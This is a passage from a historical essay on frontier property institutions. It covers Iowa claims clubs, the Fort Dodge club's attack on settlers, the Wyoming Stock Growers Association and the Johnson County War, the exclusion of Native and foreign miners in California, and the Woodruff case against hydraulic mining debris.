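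Robert Swierenga's *The Fort Dodge Claim Club, 1855-1856* summarizes a 1958 study of the clubs by the historian Allan Bogue, who could confirm the existence of only 26 in Iowa. Bogue took the names in the registers of the Johnson County, Poweshiek County and Fort Dodge clubs and looked up each one in the county land records. Members had claimed more than 160 acres, traded claims freely, and seldom got title from the government. Bogue concluded that speculators often used the clubs to make latecomers pay, which is close to what Calhoun had alleged.

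The number of clubs matters less than it may seem, because Bogue counted clubs that had left evidence and many may have left none. *Cash Sales, 1820-1840*, a chapter of Gates's history, finds at least 18 in Iowa by 1841, mostly in notices from the Burlington district, whose newspaper covered the clubs more than papers elsewhere did. Gates therefore thinks there were probably many more farther north. Shambaugh's estimate of a hundred may be too high, but Bogue's 26 is a minimum.

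Bogue's work on the registers is much stronger evidence because it compares what members claimed with what they did, but it covers only three clubs. A club whose members often traded claims had more need of a careful register, so the clubs with surviving registers may have had more speculation than most.

It is also hard to divide the members into farmers and speculators. Gates says that many settlers, perhaps most, wanted to speculate a little. A family might farm one quarter section and hold one or two more until a newcomer would pay them to give up their claim. The practice scattered the settlers and delayed roads, but it was also one of the few ways a poor family could raise money. The land records show that a man sold his claim, but not how much of the price was for fences and plowed fields and how much was for giving up the claim.

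### The Fort Dodge club

The Fort Dodge club, in northwestern Iowa, operated from July 1854 to June 1856. The Preemption Act of 1841, then in force, covered only land that the settler lived on. The club let each member claim 320 acres without living on them. He had to make improvements worth at least $10 a month, though Richards remembered that a notice and a foundation of four logs were enough.

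Swierenga reports that 255 members registered more than 83,000 acres, an average of about 320 acres each. That was also the maximum claim, so nearly all of them must have claimed as much as they could. Fifty-eight members sold all or part of their claims before the government's land sales, and usually registered new ones at once. At least eight claims changed hands two to four times in 23 months. Only 68 members bought any of their claimed land from the government.

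So at least 129 members neither sold a claim nor bought one from the government. Some may have been farmers who ran out of money. But many claimants did not live in the area. One resident, Luther Pease, held claims for a real estate agent in Cedar Falls and two other nonresidents, and another resident filed claims for six people. In April 1856 the club resolved to strike out the claims of absentees who did not appear in person by June 15.

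Richards, who arrived in 1856, wrote that most of the town's residents were speculators, land agents and professional men. They were waiting for the land west of the Des Moines River to go on sale. The club told new immigrants that anyone who settled on a member's claim would not be safe. Many went elsewhere. Others took land farther from the river and joined the club, hoping to get 160 acres under the preemption law and hold another 160 with the club's help.

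In the spring of 1856, two men named Carr and Busey came to Fort Dodge with their families and livestock, looking for land. They found most of the ground along the river empty and unimproved, and asked Richards whether the club's claims were legal. He told them the law was on their side but it would be dangerous to rely on it. They settled on two quarter sections directly across the river from the town, built cabins, and applied to the land office for preemption.

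The club sent its attorney to oppose the applications. The land officers held a hearing, at which Richards represented Carr and another lawyer represented Busey, and accepted both applications. Van Antwerp, one of the officers, had read the law against collusion to the settlers at Burlington eighteen years before, but had then let their club have its way. He ruled against the club at Fort Dodge, where he could do so in an office, with no crowd around the platform.

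Members talked of lynching the two men. A general meeting voted to order them off the land by a set date, and when they stayed, the officers called out the whole club. Nearly every member marched across the river, leaving no more than twenty men in the town. A committee went to Carr's cabin first. He and his wife stood in the doorway holding guns, and he said he would shoot the first man to come inside his fence. After that he refused to talk. The committee's spokesman told the others he had no doubt Carr would shoot.

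The crowd went on to Busey's cabin and surrounded it. Busey talked to them, which let some of the men get close enough to seize and disarm him. They tied him up, tarred and feathered him, and whipped him. They also damaged his improvements and carried his belongings off the land, but they did not go back for Carr.

Many members disapproved of what the others had done and left the club. The leaders still tried to stop Carr and Busey from completing their claims, but failed. Richards took the evidence to a grand jury, which indicted four men. The judge, McFarland, rejected two days of motions against the indictments and then moved the trial to Hardin County, where the court convicted all four. McFarland imposed only a nominal fine, which they paid.

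Richards wrote that this ended the club. Members who meant to live on their claims moved onto them and made improvements. The fine was too small to have frightened anyone by itself, but the convictions showed that a court would treat an attack on a lawful settler as a crime. The club had already lost many of the members it needed for another march. It also had little left to do, because its register closed in June 1856, shortly before the government's first land sales in the area.

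Richards had been Carr's lawyer and wrote his letter from memory in 1896. He had not seen the attack but had heard about it from Carr, Busey and members of the club. The editor who had asked for the letter never printed it, and Swierenga suspects this was because it too plainly contradicted the admiring view of the clubs common at the time. The club's register supports what Richards wrote about absentees and oversized claims, but it cannot confirm the details of the attack.

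### Did the clubs do the work of a government?

The clubs provided services that settlers needed and the federal government did not offer, and in that sense they stood in for the state, as Murtazashvili argues. In *Bandits Within the State*, Ilia and Jennifer Murtazashvili argue that organization was essential to providing these services, and that on each part of the frontier clubs soon replaced the informal habit of respecting whoever had arrived first.

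*The origins of private property rights* (Murtazashvili and Murtazashvili, 2015), a later study of rural Afghanistan, applies the same four tests to formal and informal property rights. It should be clear who owns what. The owner should be able to sell the property, keep others out, and have reason to expect that the right will last.

The Johnson County club did well on the first three. It had a public register and a court for boundary disputes, it recorded sales, and its marshals could bring sixty men to a cabin. For the fourth it depended on the government, because no club could give its members permanent title. The club could only protect their claims until the auction and then help them buy the land. It disbanded after the 1843 sale at Marion because it had nothing left to protect.

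Murtazashvili, however, criticizes the clubs as "rent-seeking organizations by design". Rent-seeking means using power or influence to get wealth that would otherwise go to somebody else, instead of producing more of it. In this account the main loser was the federal government, which could have spent the money from competitive auctions on schools, roads and defense at a time when it found taxes hard to collect. Between 1828 and 1838 the government sold about 50 million acres at an average of $1.25 an acre, the legal minimum. Murtazashvili takes this average as evidence that clubs had rigged most of the sales.

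The clubs certainly held down some prices, but the average does not show by how much. Land that nobody bought at auction stayed on sale at $1.25 an acre, so a buyer had little reason to pay more for an ordinary tract even where there was no club. Murtazashvili also supposes that the land was worth $5 an acre and puts the public's loss at over $300 million, but a difference of $3.75 an acre on 50 million acres comes to less than $190 million. The highest price for unclaimed land at Burlington was well below $5, although settlers had probably passed over those tracts because they were poorer.

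Some of the money that the clubs kept from the government was never rightly the government's. Macy reports that by the time of the sales, villages stood on some of the land and parts of it were worth more than a hundred dollars an acre. Settlers had created much of that value by building there, and in an open auction they would have had to pay for their own improvements or lose them to a higher bidder. A club protected that work when it helped a family buy its farm for $1.25 an acre. But if it also got a member two more quarter sections that he had never plowed, he gained at the public's expense, and a newcomer who wanted to farm there had to pay him or go elsewhere.

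The same register and marshals provided both kinds of protection, so Shambaugh and Bogue could each find support in the Johnson County records. The balance changed after 1841, because a settler who lived on 160 acres now had a legal right to buy them. Gates notes that clubs still had honest uses. They recorded sales, looked after buyers of town lots, and divided a quarter section when two neighbors had each improved part of it. They also gave settlers more time to pay than the law did, and in some places shared out scarce woodland in small lots, as Macy found. But members at Fort Dodge used their club mainly to hold land they did not live on, and it threatened settlers who had a better legal claim.

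## How did cattlemen control land they did not own, and why did they lose it?

A claims club had to protect its members' land only until the government sold it. Cattlemen on the northern plains could expect no such sale, because no law let them buy enough land for a ranch. *High Noon On the Western Range* (Wills and McFerrin, 2007) calculates that one person could acquire at most 1,120 acres under the federal land acts, enough dry pasture for 28 to 56 cows. The largest ranching company in Wyoming owned 123,460 cattle in 1885, according to NPS History's *Grand Teton*.

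The government also charged too much for the land, at $1.25 an acre under two of the acts. R. Taylor Dennen, the economist who wrote *Cattlemen's associations and property rights in land in the American West* (1976), estimated in a dissertation that it was worth less than ten cents an acre. Cattlemen asked Congress to change the law, failed, and kept grazing their herds on the public domain. For some years their own rules gave them much of what ownership would have. By 1892 those rules had broken down in northern Wyoming, and a group of ranchers hired gunmen.

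### The range right

A cattleman established a range right by putting his herd on public land and announcing that he had done so. In Montana, Charles Johnson published a newspaper notice claiming a valley that branched off Glendive Creek, up to its source, as a stock range: "I, the undersigned, do hereby notify the public that I claim the valley".

No court had to respect such a notice. In Idaho, according to Headlee's *Range Wars in Idaho*, the territorial supreme court refused to protect a cattleman's pasture from a sheep rancher because the cattleman had no legal right to it. But Johnson's neighbors now knew which valley he was using. They could put their herds elsewhere and expect him to stay off their ranges in return. According to a 1916 article in *The Southwestern Historical Quarterly*, the first cattlemen to arrive considered the public land they used "their range" and anyone who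 came later an intruder.

Some ranges were enormous. *Wyoming Will Be Your New Home*, Michael Cassity's history for the State Historic Preservation Office, quotes the rancher Barnett Swan, who remembered that his range seemed to cover all of Albany County and most of Laramie County. Cassity regards most such claims as unenforceable.

Wills and McFerrin think range rights were more secure than that, because people paid for them. A buyer would probably not have paid much if he expected the neighbors to ignore his purchase. One set of rights in Wyoming sold for "something over $200,000", and a cattle company valued its own at $85,000. The rancher Moreton Frewen settled debts to Fred Hesse by giving him the use of 50,000 acres.

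The prices are weaker evidence than they look, however, because they date from a boom when buyers were careless. Ranchers commonly sold herds by "book count", the number of cattle in the seller's ledger, without rounding up the animals to count them. John Clay, who inspected herds for Scottish investors, wrote that many contained only half the cattle on the books. Buyers who did not check the herds may also have overpaid for grazing rights that would not last.

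Some companies tried to secure their ranges by acquiring the land beside streams, since the dry grass around it was useless to anyone who could not water a herd. *Use and Abuse of Settlement Laws, 1880-1904*, a chapter of Gates's history, describes how they paid people to file homestead claims there and then hand over the land. They also fenced public land and threatened anyone who cut the wire. One mail carrier had to get out of his buggy at the fences or drive miles around them.

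### How the roundup kept people out

Most of the range had no fences, so cattle wandered, sometimes a hundred miles or more. A rancher needed his neighbors' help to find his animals, and this gave the ranchers' associations their power.

The most successful association began in 1872, when five cattlemen met in a livery stable in Cheyenne to organize against cattle thieves. According to the American Heritage Center's *Wyoming Stock Growers Association records, 1857-2022*, the group took the name Wyoming Stock Growers Association in 1879. It held its first roundups in two districts in 1874, and ten years later it had 31 districts covering almost the whole territory. A foreman in each district settled disputes and told the ranchers when they could take their cattle home. A participant in the 1883 roundup on Crazy Woman Creek counted 400 men, 1,400 horses and 27 wagons.

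A joint roundup saved labor and was easier on the grass and the cattle, because twenty ranchers with mixed herds, each searching the same country alone, would have driven the same animals together twenty times. The joint roundup also determined who got the calves. Under the custom of the range, an unbranded calf belonged to whoever branded it, so a man who started early could take calves from other people's cows. At first the ranchers divided mavericks under agreed rules, such as a proportional share for each rancher, but these agreements began to fail as the range filled up.

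A new member of the association needed a sponsor and the approval of a committee, which turned away men it considered to be of "bad character". An outsider could still lawfully put cattle on public land, but getting them back was much harder for him than for a member.

### How custom became law

In 1882, 55 percent of Wyoming's territorial legislators were stockmen, and at least a third belonged to the association. From 1875 to 1890, an association member always chaired the legislative committee on livestock. The legislature put the association in charge of registering brands. It also made cattle owners liable for damage to crops only if their animals broke through a lawful fence, so a farmer who wanted to keep cattle out had to pay for fencing.

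The Maverick Law of 1884 gave the association legal control of the roundup, including when it took place, who could join it and who got the mavericks. Wyoming History Day's *Maverick Bill* explains that only members could buy mavericks at the association's auctions, and that a cowboy outside the association who branded one was considered a rustler. The association also barred cowboys who owned cattle from its roundup.

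If a homesteader's unbranded calf strayed and the roundup crew found it without its mother, the association could sell it to one of his larger neighbors. Even a brand did not make a nonmember's cattle safe. Wills and McFerrin report that the association seized nonmembers' cattle that turned up in the roundup and sold them at auction. An owner could ask for the money, but the association decided what counted as proof of ownership.

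The association also sold mavericks to pay for enforcement. In 1875 its members taxed themselves to hire detectives, and the next year they persuaded the county to contribute $150 a month for two months. Ten years later the association had 22 inspectors and detectives and spent nearly $950,000 on them, in 2005 dollars. Most of that money came from selling mavericks, some of which must have belonged to people outside the association.

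Cattlemen in Montana made many of the same rules but could not get most of them passed into law. They too barred their cowboys from owning cattle, but soon dropped the ban because, as Morriss explains, they decided that a cowboy would take better care of a herd if he owned some of the cattle in it.

### How the ranchers lost control

Settlers could get legal title, which the ranchers could not. Cassity cites Francis Tanner's study of land records for Johnson County in northern Wyoming (not the Iowa county where settlers formed a claims club). Between 1884 and 1890 the government issued 213 titles there. Only 18 came under the Homestead Act. More than half came under the Desert Land Act of 1877, which sold up to 640 acres to people who would irrigate them.

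These claims covered only about 100 square miles in total, but most of the land was on or near streams. A few families along a creek could therefore cut a herd off from water and make a much larger range useless. New technology helped these families stay. *Rise and Fall of the Cowboy* (2019) describes self-regulating windmills that pumped 150 gallons of water an hour from deep wells, and barbed wire that finally gave farmers an affordable way to stop cattle.

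The ranchers also damaged their own ranges. A range right helped keep other people's herds away, but it did little to limit how many cattle its holder brought in. John W. Davis writes in *The Johnson County War* that most big ranchers had little idea how many animals their land could feed. When cattle prices started falling after 1882, they brought in still more. Nobody could tell how overcrowded the range was. County assessors counted about 750,000 cattle in Wyoming in 1884, but an estimate for the next year was 1.5 million. Owners had good reason to report low numbers to the assessors, because they paid tax on their cattle.

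A drought in 1886 and a terrible winter killed huge numbers of cattle and bankrupted many companies. Wills and McFerrin report that the association's membership fell from 349 to 183 in 1889. Cassity puts the peak at about 400 members in 1884 and the low point in 1887 or 1888. Either way, the association lost around half its members, and in 1888 it could no longer afford its detective bureau.

The surviving ranches needed fewer cowboys, and many of those they dismissed filed land claims and started small herds. The ranchers responded by extending their blacklist so that no member would employ a cowboy who owned cattle, which gave these men even more reason to go into business for themselves.

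It is harder to say when the association lost its hold on the legislature. Wills and McFerrin count the creation of a public livestock board, which took over the roundup, as a defeat. But Cassity cites the historian W. Turrentine Jackson, who called the 1888 law creating the livestock commission the association's greatest achievement of that session. Jackson's view fits later events, since the commission kept seizing suspected rustlers' cattle until 1893. The repeal of the Maverick Law in 1891 was a clearer loss. Wyoming had become a state the year before, and voters now had more say in choosing its officials.

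### The invasion of Johnson County

Nate Champion ran about 200 cattle on public land in Johnson County and insisted, correctly under the law, that he had as much right to the grass as any big rancher. A reporter friendly to the ranchers called him "king of the cattle thieves", but nobody ever charged him with theft.

Early on November 1, 1891, a squad working for the association burst into Champion's cabin and fired at him from so close that the powder burned his face, but they all missed. Champion shot two of them, one fatally, and recognized another as Joe Elliott, an association detective. About a month later, somebody murdered two local men who had heard a member of the squad name the others. In February 1892 Champion testified against Elliott, and the court ordered Elliott to stand trial for attempted murder.

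Meanwhile, small ranchers and farmers had formed their own association. They announced a roundup for May 1, one month before the official one according to True West's *Rustlers Nate Champion and his brother Dudley Champion*. Going first would let them reach the unbranded calves before the big ranchers, who stood to lose the advantage that had held their association together.

On April 5, 1892, 52 armed men left Cheyenne on a private train. They included some of Wyoming's most powerful cattlemen and 23 hired gunmen, and they carried a list of 70 people to shoot or hang. They went first to the KC Ranch, where Champion was staying, and killed his companion, Nick Ray. Champion held them off for hours, until they set fire to the cabin and shot him dead as he came out.

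By then people in the area had raised the alarm. The invaders took shelter at another ranch, where a sheriff's posse that grew to more than 400 men surrounded them for three days. The posse was moving forward behind a wall of logs on wheels, with dynamite captured from the invaders' own wagons, when federal soldiers arrived. Governor Amos Barber, who had known about the plan and supported it, had asked President Benjamin Harrison for help. (Wills and McFerrin print "Harding" by mistake.)

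The soldiers arrested the invaders and probably saved their lives. Barber then prevented anyone from questioning the invaders. Johnson County ran out of money paying for the prosecution and for the prisoners' food and lodging. The court also could not find a jury, and it dismissed the charges. That autumn, voters turned against the Republicans, whom they associated with the cattlemen. In 1893 the association, still short of money, opened its membership to every stock grower in Wyoming.

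The economists Wills and McFerrin think the rival roundup set off the expedition, while Davis thinks Elliott's trial did, because a convicted Elliott might have named his employers to shorten his sentence. The invaders went after Champion, the main witness, before riding on to the county seat, which supports Davis's explanation. But they could have silenced one witness without an army or a list of 70 names. Many of them probably wanted to drive out their competitors anyway, and the approaching trial made the matter urgent.

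### When does a land dispute turn violent?

Most disputes between ranchers and homesteaders did not end in a battle. To explain why this one did, Wills and McFerrin adapted a model that Libecap and two other economists, Lee Alston and Bernardo Mueller, had built for land conflicts in the Brazilian Amazon. Landless peasants in Brazil occupied farms that other people owned, whereas in Wyoming it was the newcomers who could gain legal title.

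In the model, ranchers and homesteaders each choose how much effort to put into winning a piece of land worth L. Let β be the chance that the ranchers keep the land through their own efforts. If those efforts fail, the federal government steps in for the homesteaders with probability θ, and otherwise the ranchers still keep the land. Before costs, the ranchers can expect βL + (1 − β)(1 − θ)L, and the homesteaders (1 − β)θL. Ranchers can spend money to raise β, for example by hiring gunmen. Homesteaders can raise θ by occupying the land and resisting eviction.

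Suppose the land is worth $10,000, β is 60 percent and θ is 50 percent. The ranchers can expect $8,000 and the homesteaders $2,000. If hiring more gunmen raises β to 70 percent, the ranchers gain $500. Now suppose a new administration in Washington favors homesteaders and θ rises to 80 percent. The same gunmen are now worth $800 to the ranchers. Federal support for homesteaders can give ranchers more reason to use force, because they can no longer count on keeping the land without it.

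Violence becomes more likely when both sides increase their efforts. Wills and McFerrin identify six conditions that affect this and argue that all six changed in ways that made violence more likely.

| Condition | Change that makes violence more likely | Evidence from Wyoming |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the land | Rise | From 1884 to 1891, crop prices rose 38 percent and freight costs fell 37 percent |
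| Cost of defending a claim | Fall | The price of barbed wire, adjusted for inflation, fell by almost two-thirds in the 1880s |
| Strength of the ranchers' own institutions | Fall | The association had 22 inspectors and detectives in 1885 and eight in 1892 |
| Federal support for homesteaders | Rise | Congress outlawed fences around public land in 1885 |
| Local government support for ranchers | Fall | Johnson County courts convicted in five of nine theft cases in 1885, and in none of 14 in 1889 |
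| Ratio of cattlemen to homesteaders | Fall, until the sides are about equal | An estimated 1.09 in Johnson County, against 1.34 in the whole state |

The last condition matters because a side that is sure to lose will not fight. According to this account, ranchers in southern Wyoming were so dominant that homesteaders had little reason to resist them, while in the northeast either side could hope to win.

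The model produces these predictions only with an added assumption. In the model, ranchers increase their effort when homesteaders do, but homesteaders cut back when ranchers increase theirs. A rise in the value of the land therefore gives homesteaders more reason to fight, but the ranchers' stronger response discourages them, so homesteaders' total effort could rise or fall. Wills and McFerrin assume that homesteaders always react more strongly to a change in conditions, since a homestead was usually everything its owner had. This is plausible, but they had no data to test it.

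The evidence has gaps too. Barbed wire became cheaper and Congress banned the fences all over the West, so neither can explain why the fighting happened in Johnson County. Cattle prices fell by 29 percent while crop prices rose, which suggests the land was becoming less valuable to ranchers and more valuable to farmers, but the model uses a single value for both. The failed prosecutions may not show that local courts had turned against the ranchers. Davis found the 1889 cases badly flawed, apparently because large rewards had encouraged weak accusations.

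Only the population ratio compares Wyoming's counties directly, and it is an estimate. The census counted cattlemen and farmers by state, so Wills and McFerrin inferred each county's ratio from how much of its farmland grew grain. This method gives Fremont County a ratio of 1.05, even closer to 1 than Johnson County's, but nobody invaded Fremont County. The census also counted every stock raiser and herder as a cattleman, which would have included small ranchers like Champion, whom the model groups with the homesteaders.

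The model is most useful for explaining how a dispute can become more dangerous as the weaker side gains ground. It gives much less reason to think anyone could have predicted this particular war.

### Was the West mostly peaceful?

Anderson and Hill argued in *American Experiment in Anarcho-Capitalism* (1979) that the West was much less violent than its reputation, because settlers organized to protect property without waiting for a government. They developed the argument in *The Not So Wild, Wild West* (2004). Wills and McFerrin largely agree, noting that most land in Wyoming passed from the public domain to private owners without organized fighting. They treat the Johnson County War as a rare exception that needs explaining.

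Anderson and Hill also explain some of the exceptions. In a passage that Morriss quotes, they attribute the fights between cattlemen and sheepmen to the "institutional incompatibility" of their ways of working, not to any natural conflict between the animals. Sheepmen and farmers had no use for a cattle roundup, so cattlemen could not make them comply by excluding them from it.

But a lack of battles does not show that people accepted the ranchers' rules. By Wills and McFerrin's reasoning, southern Wyoming could have been quiet because homesteaders there knew they would lose. Ranchers could also frighten many people with a few killings. In 1889 six cattlemen hanged two homesteaders, Ellen Watson and Jim Averell, whose land lay in the middle of the cattlemen's range. A count of armed conflicts would miss any family that then settled somewhere else.

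In 1890 Montana had 79 cattlemen for every 100 farmers, so neither group far outnumbered the other, and its ranchers had less political power than Wyoming's. The model would predict trouble under those two conditions. Yet Morriss finds that the associations got along much better with outsiders in Montana than in Wyoming, and argues that Wyoming's cattlemen became so oppressive only because they controlled the government.

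Montana's ranchers also used violence, though. According to a thesis by Richard Mueller, the ranch manager Granville Stuart led a secret campaign in 1884 that killed between 19 and 23 alleged horse thieves, and later operations may have brought the total to 35. The invaders killed far fewer people in Johnson County. Since the Montana targets were suspected thieves, Morriss may still be right that Montana's ranchers got along better with farmers.

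In the Texas Panhandle, ranchers could own their ranges because the state owned the land and sold it in large tracts. They fenced it, drilled wells, and welcomed farmers as potential buyers. Morriss credits clear ownership with preventing most of the disputes that troubled the northern plains. Ranchers there still used force against rustlers, and one ranch bought its cowboys powerful rifles and told them to shoot at any stranger in its pastures.

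## Did these rules protect anyone outside the group?

Ranchers in the Texas Panhandle welcomed farmers because they hoped to sell them land. People who had nothing the members wanted could expect much worse treatment. Members kept out or drove away those who tried to use the same gold or land. Others lived far from the mines and had no interest in a claim, but mine waste buried their farms.

### Who could mine in California?

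Native Californians were among the first to mine gold in 1848, but American miners soon drove them out of the goldfields. During the gold rush and the two decades after it, miners, militias and soldiers killed thousands of Native people in California, sometimes attacking whole villages. In January 1851 the state's first governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature to expect that a war of extermination would continue until the Native people were extinct.

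Mining-camp customs did little to protect Native miners. A Native miner who defended his claim, as an American would have done, risked his life and had little reason to expect the camp to take his side.

Spanish-speaking miners had more protection on paper. The 1848 treaty that ended the war between Mexico and the United States let Mexicans who stayed in California become US citizens. Goode and Caragozian (2023) explain in *California Without Law* that it also promised to protect their property as fully as that of other citizens. The treaty did not cover miners who arrived later from Mexico or Chile, and Americans in the diggings often drove out Spanish speakers without asking which group they were in. The Americans could not have thought them poor miners, since Clay and Wright, in Cole and Ostrom's book, report that in the 1850s people considered it a great advantage to have a Chilean in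 their party.

In April 1850 the California legislature taxed every miner who was not a citizen $20 a month, more than three days' pay for a hired miner. Merchants and newspaper editors protested, and the legislature repealed the tax in 1851, then brought it back at a lower rate in 1852. Merchants gained from anything that increased mining, so they were probably defending their own trade, and foreign miners got some relief because they were also customers.

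Few of the early California codes restricted foreign miners, but a camp could drive people away without writing a rule about it. Written restrictions were more common in the Idaho and Montana camps that Limbaugh studied, where most early codes let only US citizens hold claims and some excluded nonresidents. Limbaugh found 1,063 claimholders from 1862 to 1864 in the 1870 census, which listed five as black and the rest as white.

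Josiah Royce, a philosopher who grew up in California, argued that mining brought out the worst in Americans, and many later historians agree. Susan Lee Johnson, for example, found that white American men in the southern mines used fear and force to suppress minorities. Historians used to describe the mining camps as models of democracy. Charles Shinn wrote in 1885 that easily found gold gave everyone an even start, and in 1948 John Caughey still praised the miners' meetings for including anyone who worked as a miner.

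Both accounts can be true of the same camp. An American who arrived late and had no claim could vote to shrink earlier arrivals' claims, while a Chilean who had arrived before any of them might lose his claim altogether.

### Land taken from Native nations

The farmers' clubs also depended on excluding people, although the government did most of the excluding. The Johnson County club in Iowa, which admitted only white men, divided up land that had recently belonged to the Sauk and Fox nations.

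Murtazashvili argues in *Property rights, selective enforcement, and the destruction of wealth on Indian lands* that the US government protected the property of some groups at the expense of others, though it is often cited as having protected everyone's. In 1830, for example, Congress passed both a general preemption law for squatters and the Indian Removal Act, which offered Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for more valuable land in the east.

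People often defended squatters by saying they had cleared and farmed the land. Many Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw and Creek families also farmed, typically cultivating five to seven acres, but the government still deported their nations to what is now Oklahoma. Native people also had property customs. Some farming nations marked the corners of their fields with stones bearing the name of the clan that owned them. On the plains, buffalo hunters marked their arrows so that the man who killed an animal could claim the best meat. Congress eventually turned many of the settlers' customs into legal rights, but not these Native customs.

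Murtazashvili uses a theory by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney to explain when the government took land by force. In this theory, a government that wants land can bargain or fight for it, and fights more often when fighting becomes cheaper. After the Civil War the regular army took over from local militias, which lowered the cost of fighting, and by the end of the century it had defeated the western Native nations. The theory fits those later wars better than the deportations of the 1830s, which took place decades before fighting became cheaper.

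In 1887 the Dawes Act promised Native people farms of 160 acres, the same size as a homestead. But the government held each farm in trust, and the owner could not sell it or borrow against it until a federal agent had declared him "competent", a requirement squatters had not faced. The government also opened reservation land that it considered surplus to white settlers. By 1934 Native nations and individuals had about 47 million acres left in trust. Another 22 million acres had passed into full private ownership, and most of the owners were not Native.

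The claims clubs did not sign the treaties or command the army, so they were not directly responsible for most of this. But settlers often moved in before the government had reached an agreement with the people living there. Murtazashvili also notes that the government later gave land away partly to fill the frontier with settlers, which made it cheaper to police. Squatters were useful to a government that wanted to hold this land, which helps explain why it forgave them so often.

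### How hydraulic mining buried farms

People downstream from the gold mines were citizens, and many had full title to their land. At first they had little to fear, because a miner with a shovel could not move much earth. In the 1850s, however, miners began washing away whole hillsides with jets of water. They ran the mud through long wooden troughs called sluices, where mercury caught the gold, and let the rest flow into the nearest stream.

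The early jets came from canvas or rubber hoses with nozzles no more than an inch wide. Later machines, such as the Monitor and the Little Giant, had nozzles of four to nine inches. The federal Circuit Court in California said in *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co.* (1884) that one eight-inch nozzle discharged 185,000 cubic feet of water an hour, enough to fill two Olympic swimming pools. If the gravel was too hard, miners first broke it up with as much as 20 tons of gunpowder in a single blast. At the North Bloomfield mine, they often worked all night under electric lights.

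The geologist Grove Karl Gilbert surveyed many of the old pits for *Hydraulic-Mining Debris in the Sierra Nevada* (1917). He estimated that the miners had moved 1,555 million cubic yards of earth, nearly eight times the amount moved to build the Panama Canal. About 684 million of that came from the Yuba River basin. Most of the total must have washed out before the court stopped the dumping, since James (1999) puts the sediment produced between 1853 and 1884 at more than a billion cubic meters, or about 1,300 million cubic yards. The court's figure of just over 100 million cubic yards for the mines along the Yuba was therefore probably far too low.

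Before hydraulic mining, the lower Yuba flowed between banks 15 to 20 feet high, past some of the best farms and orchards in California. A great flood in 1862 carried debris from the mountains onto part of this land. Mining continued, and by 1884 sand and gravel had filled the channel to a depth of at least 25 feet and buried over 15,000 acres. The river had risen above the surrounding land, and only levees kept it from spreading farther.

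A former state senator named Teegarden owned 1,275 acres beside the Yuba. He built three miles of levee, but mining debris covered all but 75 acres three to five feet deep, and he received no compensation.

The city of Marysville, where the Yuba joins the Feather River, began building levees in about 1868 and had to raise them almost every year. In 1875 a levee broke and the city flooded for the first time. Water seeped into basements whenever the river rose, so people stopped using them. In 1881 residents worked through the night piling sandbags to prevent another flood. The local levee tax sometimes reached 6 percent of a property's assessed value, or $300 a year on a house assessed at $5,000.

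The damage extended beyond Marysville. By 1881 debris had raised the low-water level of the Sacramento River by six feet at the city of Sacramento. Farther downstream, debris filled a channel that ocean steamers once used, until even shallow-draft riverboats could not get through.

The state and the companies both tried to hold the debris back. The state built a brush dam two miles long across the Yuba, but an ordinary flood broke it in the next rainy season, and much of the rest later burned. The North Bloomfield company built a dam 50 feet high, but it filled up and new debris passed over it. The miners also paid $86,000 for an eight-mile levee to protect farmland south of the Yuba. In June 1883 one company's reservoir dam gave way, and the flood traveled 85 miles in about ten hours and broke that levee in three places.

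### Why the farmers went to court

The miners' rules gave the farmers no way to complain. A district's code covered claims within its boundaries, and a farmer 50 miles away had no claim there and could not take part in its meetings. A miner could lose his claim if he left it idle, but he could not lose it because of what he washed into the river.

An ordinary lawsuit for damages was almost useless too. A farmer would have had to sue every miner on the Yuba separately, perhaps thousands of them. He could not have shown which miner's gravel was on his land, so even if he won, he would have received only a token sum.

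A property owner named Woodruff therefore asked the federal court for an injunction to stop the dumping. He owned a half share in two farms on the Feather River and a block of stores in Marysville. Debris had buried 125 acres of the farmland, and the 1875 flood had collapsed the stores' roof. Because he had suffered damage of his own, he could sue over a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community.

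The mining companies argued that the miners' customs allowed them to put debris in the rivers. A state law of 1851 required courts to follow local customs in disputes over mining claims, and Congress had recognized those customs in 1866. Judge Lorenzo Sawyer replied that these laws concerned miners' rights only "as between themselves" and gave them no rights over farms in the valley. He added that even if a custom of burying other people's land existed, it would be unreasonable and would violate the state and federal constitutions.

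Sawyer also rejected the companies' other arguments. They said the government had permitted the dumping by encouraging mining, but he found no law that expressly allowed it. They had been dumping debris for more than five years, long enough under California law to acquire some rights over another person's land, but he held that nobody could acquire a right to continue a public nuisance. He refused to weigh the value of the mines against the damage, because he thought small owners would eventually lose everything if courts always favored the larger interest.

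The companies' best argument was that a large dam could make mining safe. Most of the expert witnesses agreed, but others did not, and every dam so far had failed. Some witnesses thought even a sound dam would hold back only about 70 percent of the debris. On January 7, 1884, Sawyer permanently banned the dumping, but allowed the companies to ask him to change the order if they built something that worked. Judge Matthew Deady agreed, and wrote that without such protection the weak would be at the mercy of the strong.

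The ruling came 22 years after the flood that had first alarmed the farmers. In 1893 Congress created a commission that could license hydraulic mining if the miners kept their debris out of the rivers. Miners could do this cheaply in only a few places, so little mining resumed.

In 1904 the California Miners' Association complained that the injunctions had left property worth over $100 million idle. It also said that courts and farmers had blamed miners for damage caused by natural erosion. Gilbert's estimates for the Yuba basin provide a check on the second complaint.

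| Source of debris in the Yuba basin since 1849 | Million cubic yards |
|---|---|
| Hydraulic mining | 684 |
| Farming | 18 |
| Roads and trails | 3.3 |
| Overgrazing | 1 |
| Natural erosion and ordinary grazing | 10 |

The figures for sources other than mining are rough, but even five times Gilbert's estimate of natural erosion would be less than a tenth of the debris from the mines. The miners' argument was stronger across the whole Sacramento basin, where other sources, especially farming, produced 420 million cubic yards, compared with 1,400 million from mining.

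### Were the codes meant to prevent this?

A defender of the mining codes could say that miners wrote them to decide who could dig where, and that the codes did this well. Clay and Wright credit the codes with controlling violence, which let miners spend most of their energy on mining. The men who adopted a code at Poverty Hill in 1851 had probably never seen a hydraulic mine, and they had no authority over farms in the valley.

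This is a fair defense of the early codes, but it is weaker for the later miners. After 1862 they knew about the debris, and miners had always been able to change their rules at a meeting. They also knew the idea that a man should pay for the harm he caused. Sawyer cited a California case that made a ditch owner responsible if his neglected ditch washed away a neighbor's soil or covered it with sand. In a case like that, the neighbor knew whose ditch had broken, but the farmers on the Yuba had thousands of miners above them, and no single miner could have saved their land by stopping.

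The defense is even weaker for the expulsions, because miners in the districts whose codes restricted foreigners intended to affect outsiders. And when Americans drove other miners away, they left more ground for themselves, which may have made it easier to keep the peace with one another.

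## Why did the law adopt some of these rules and reject others?

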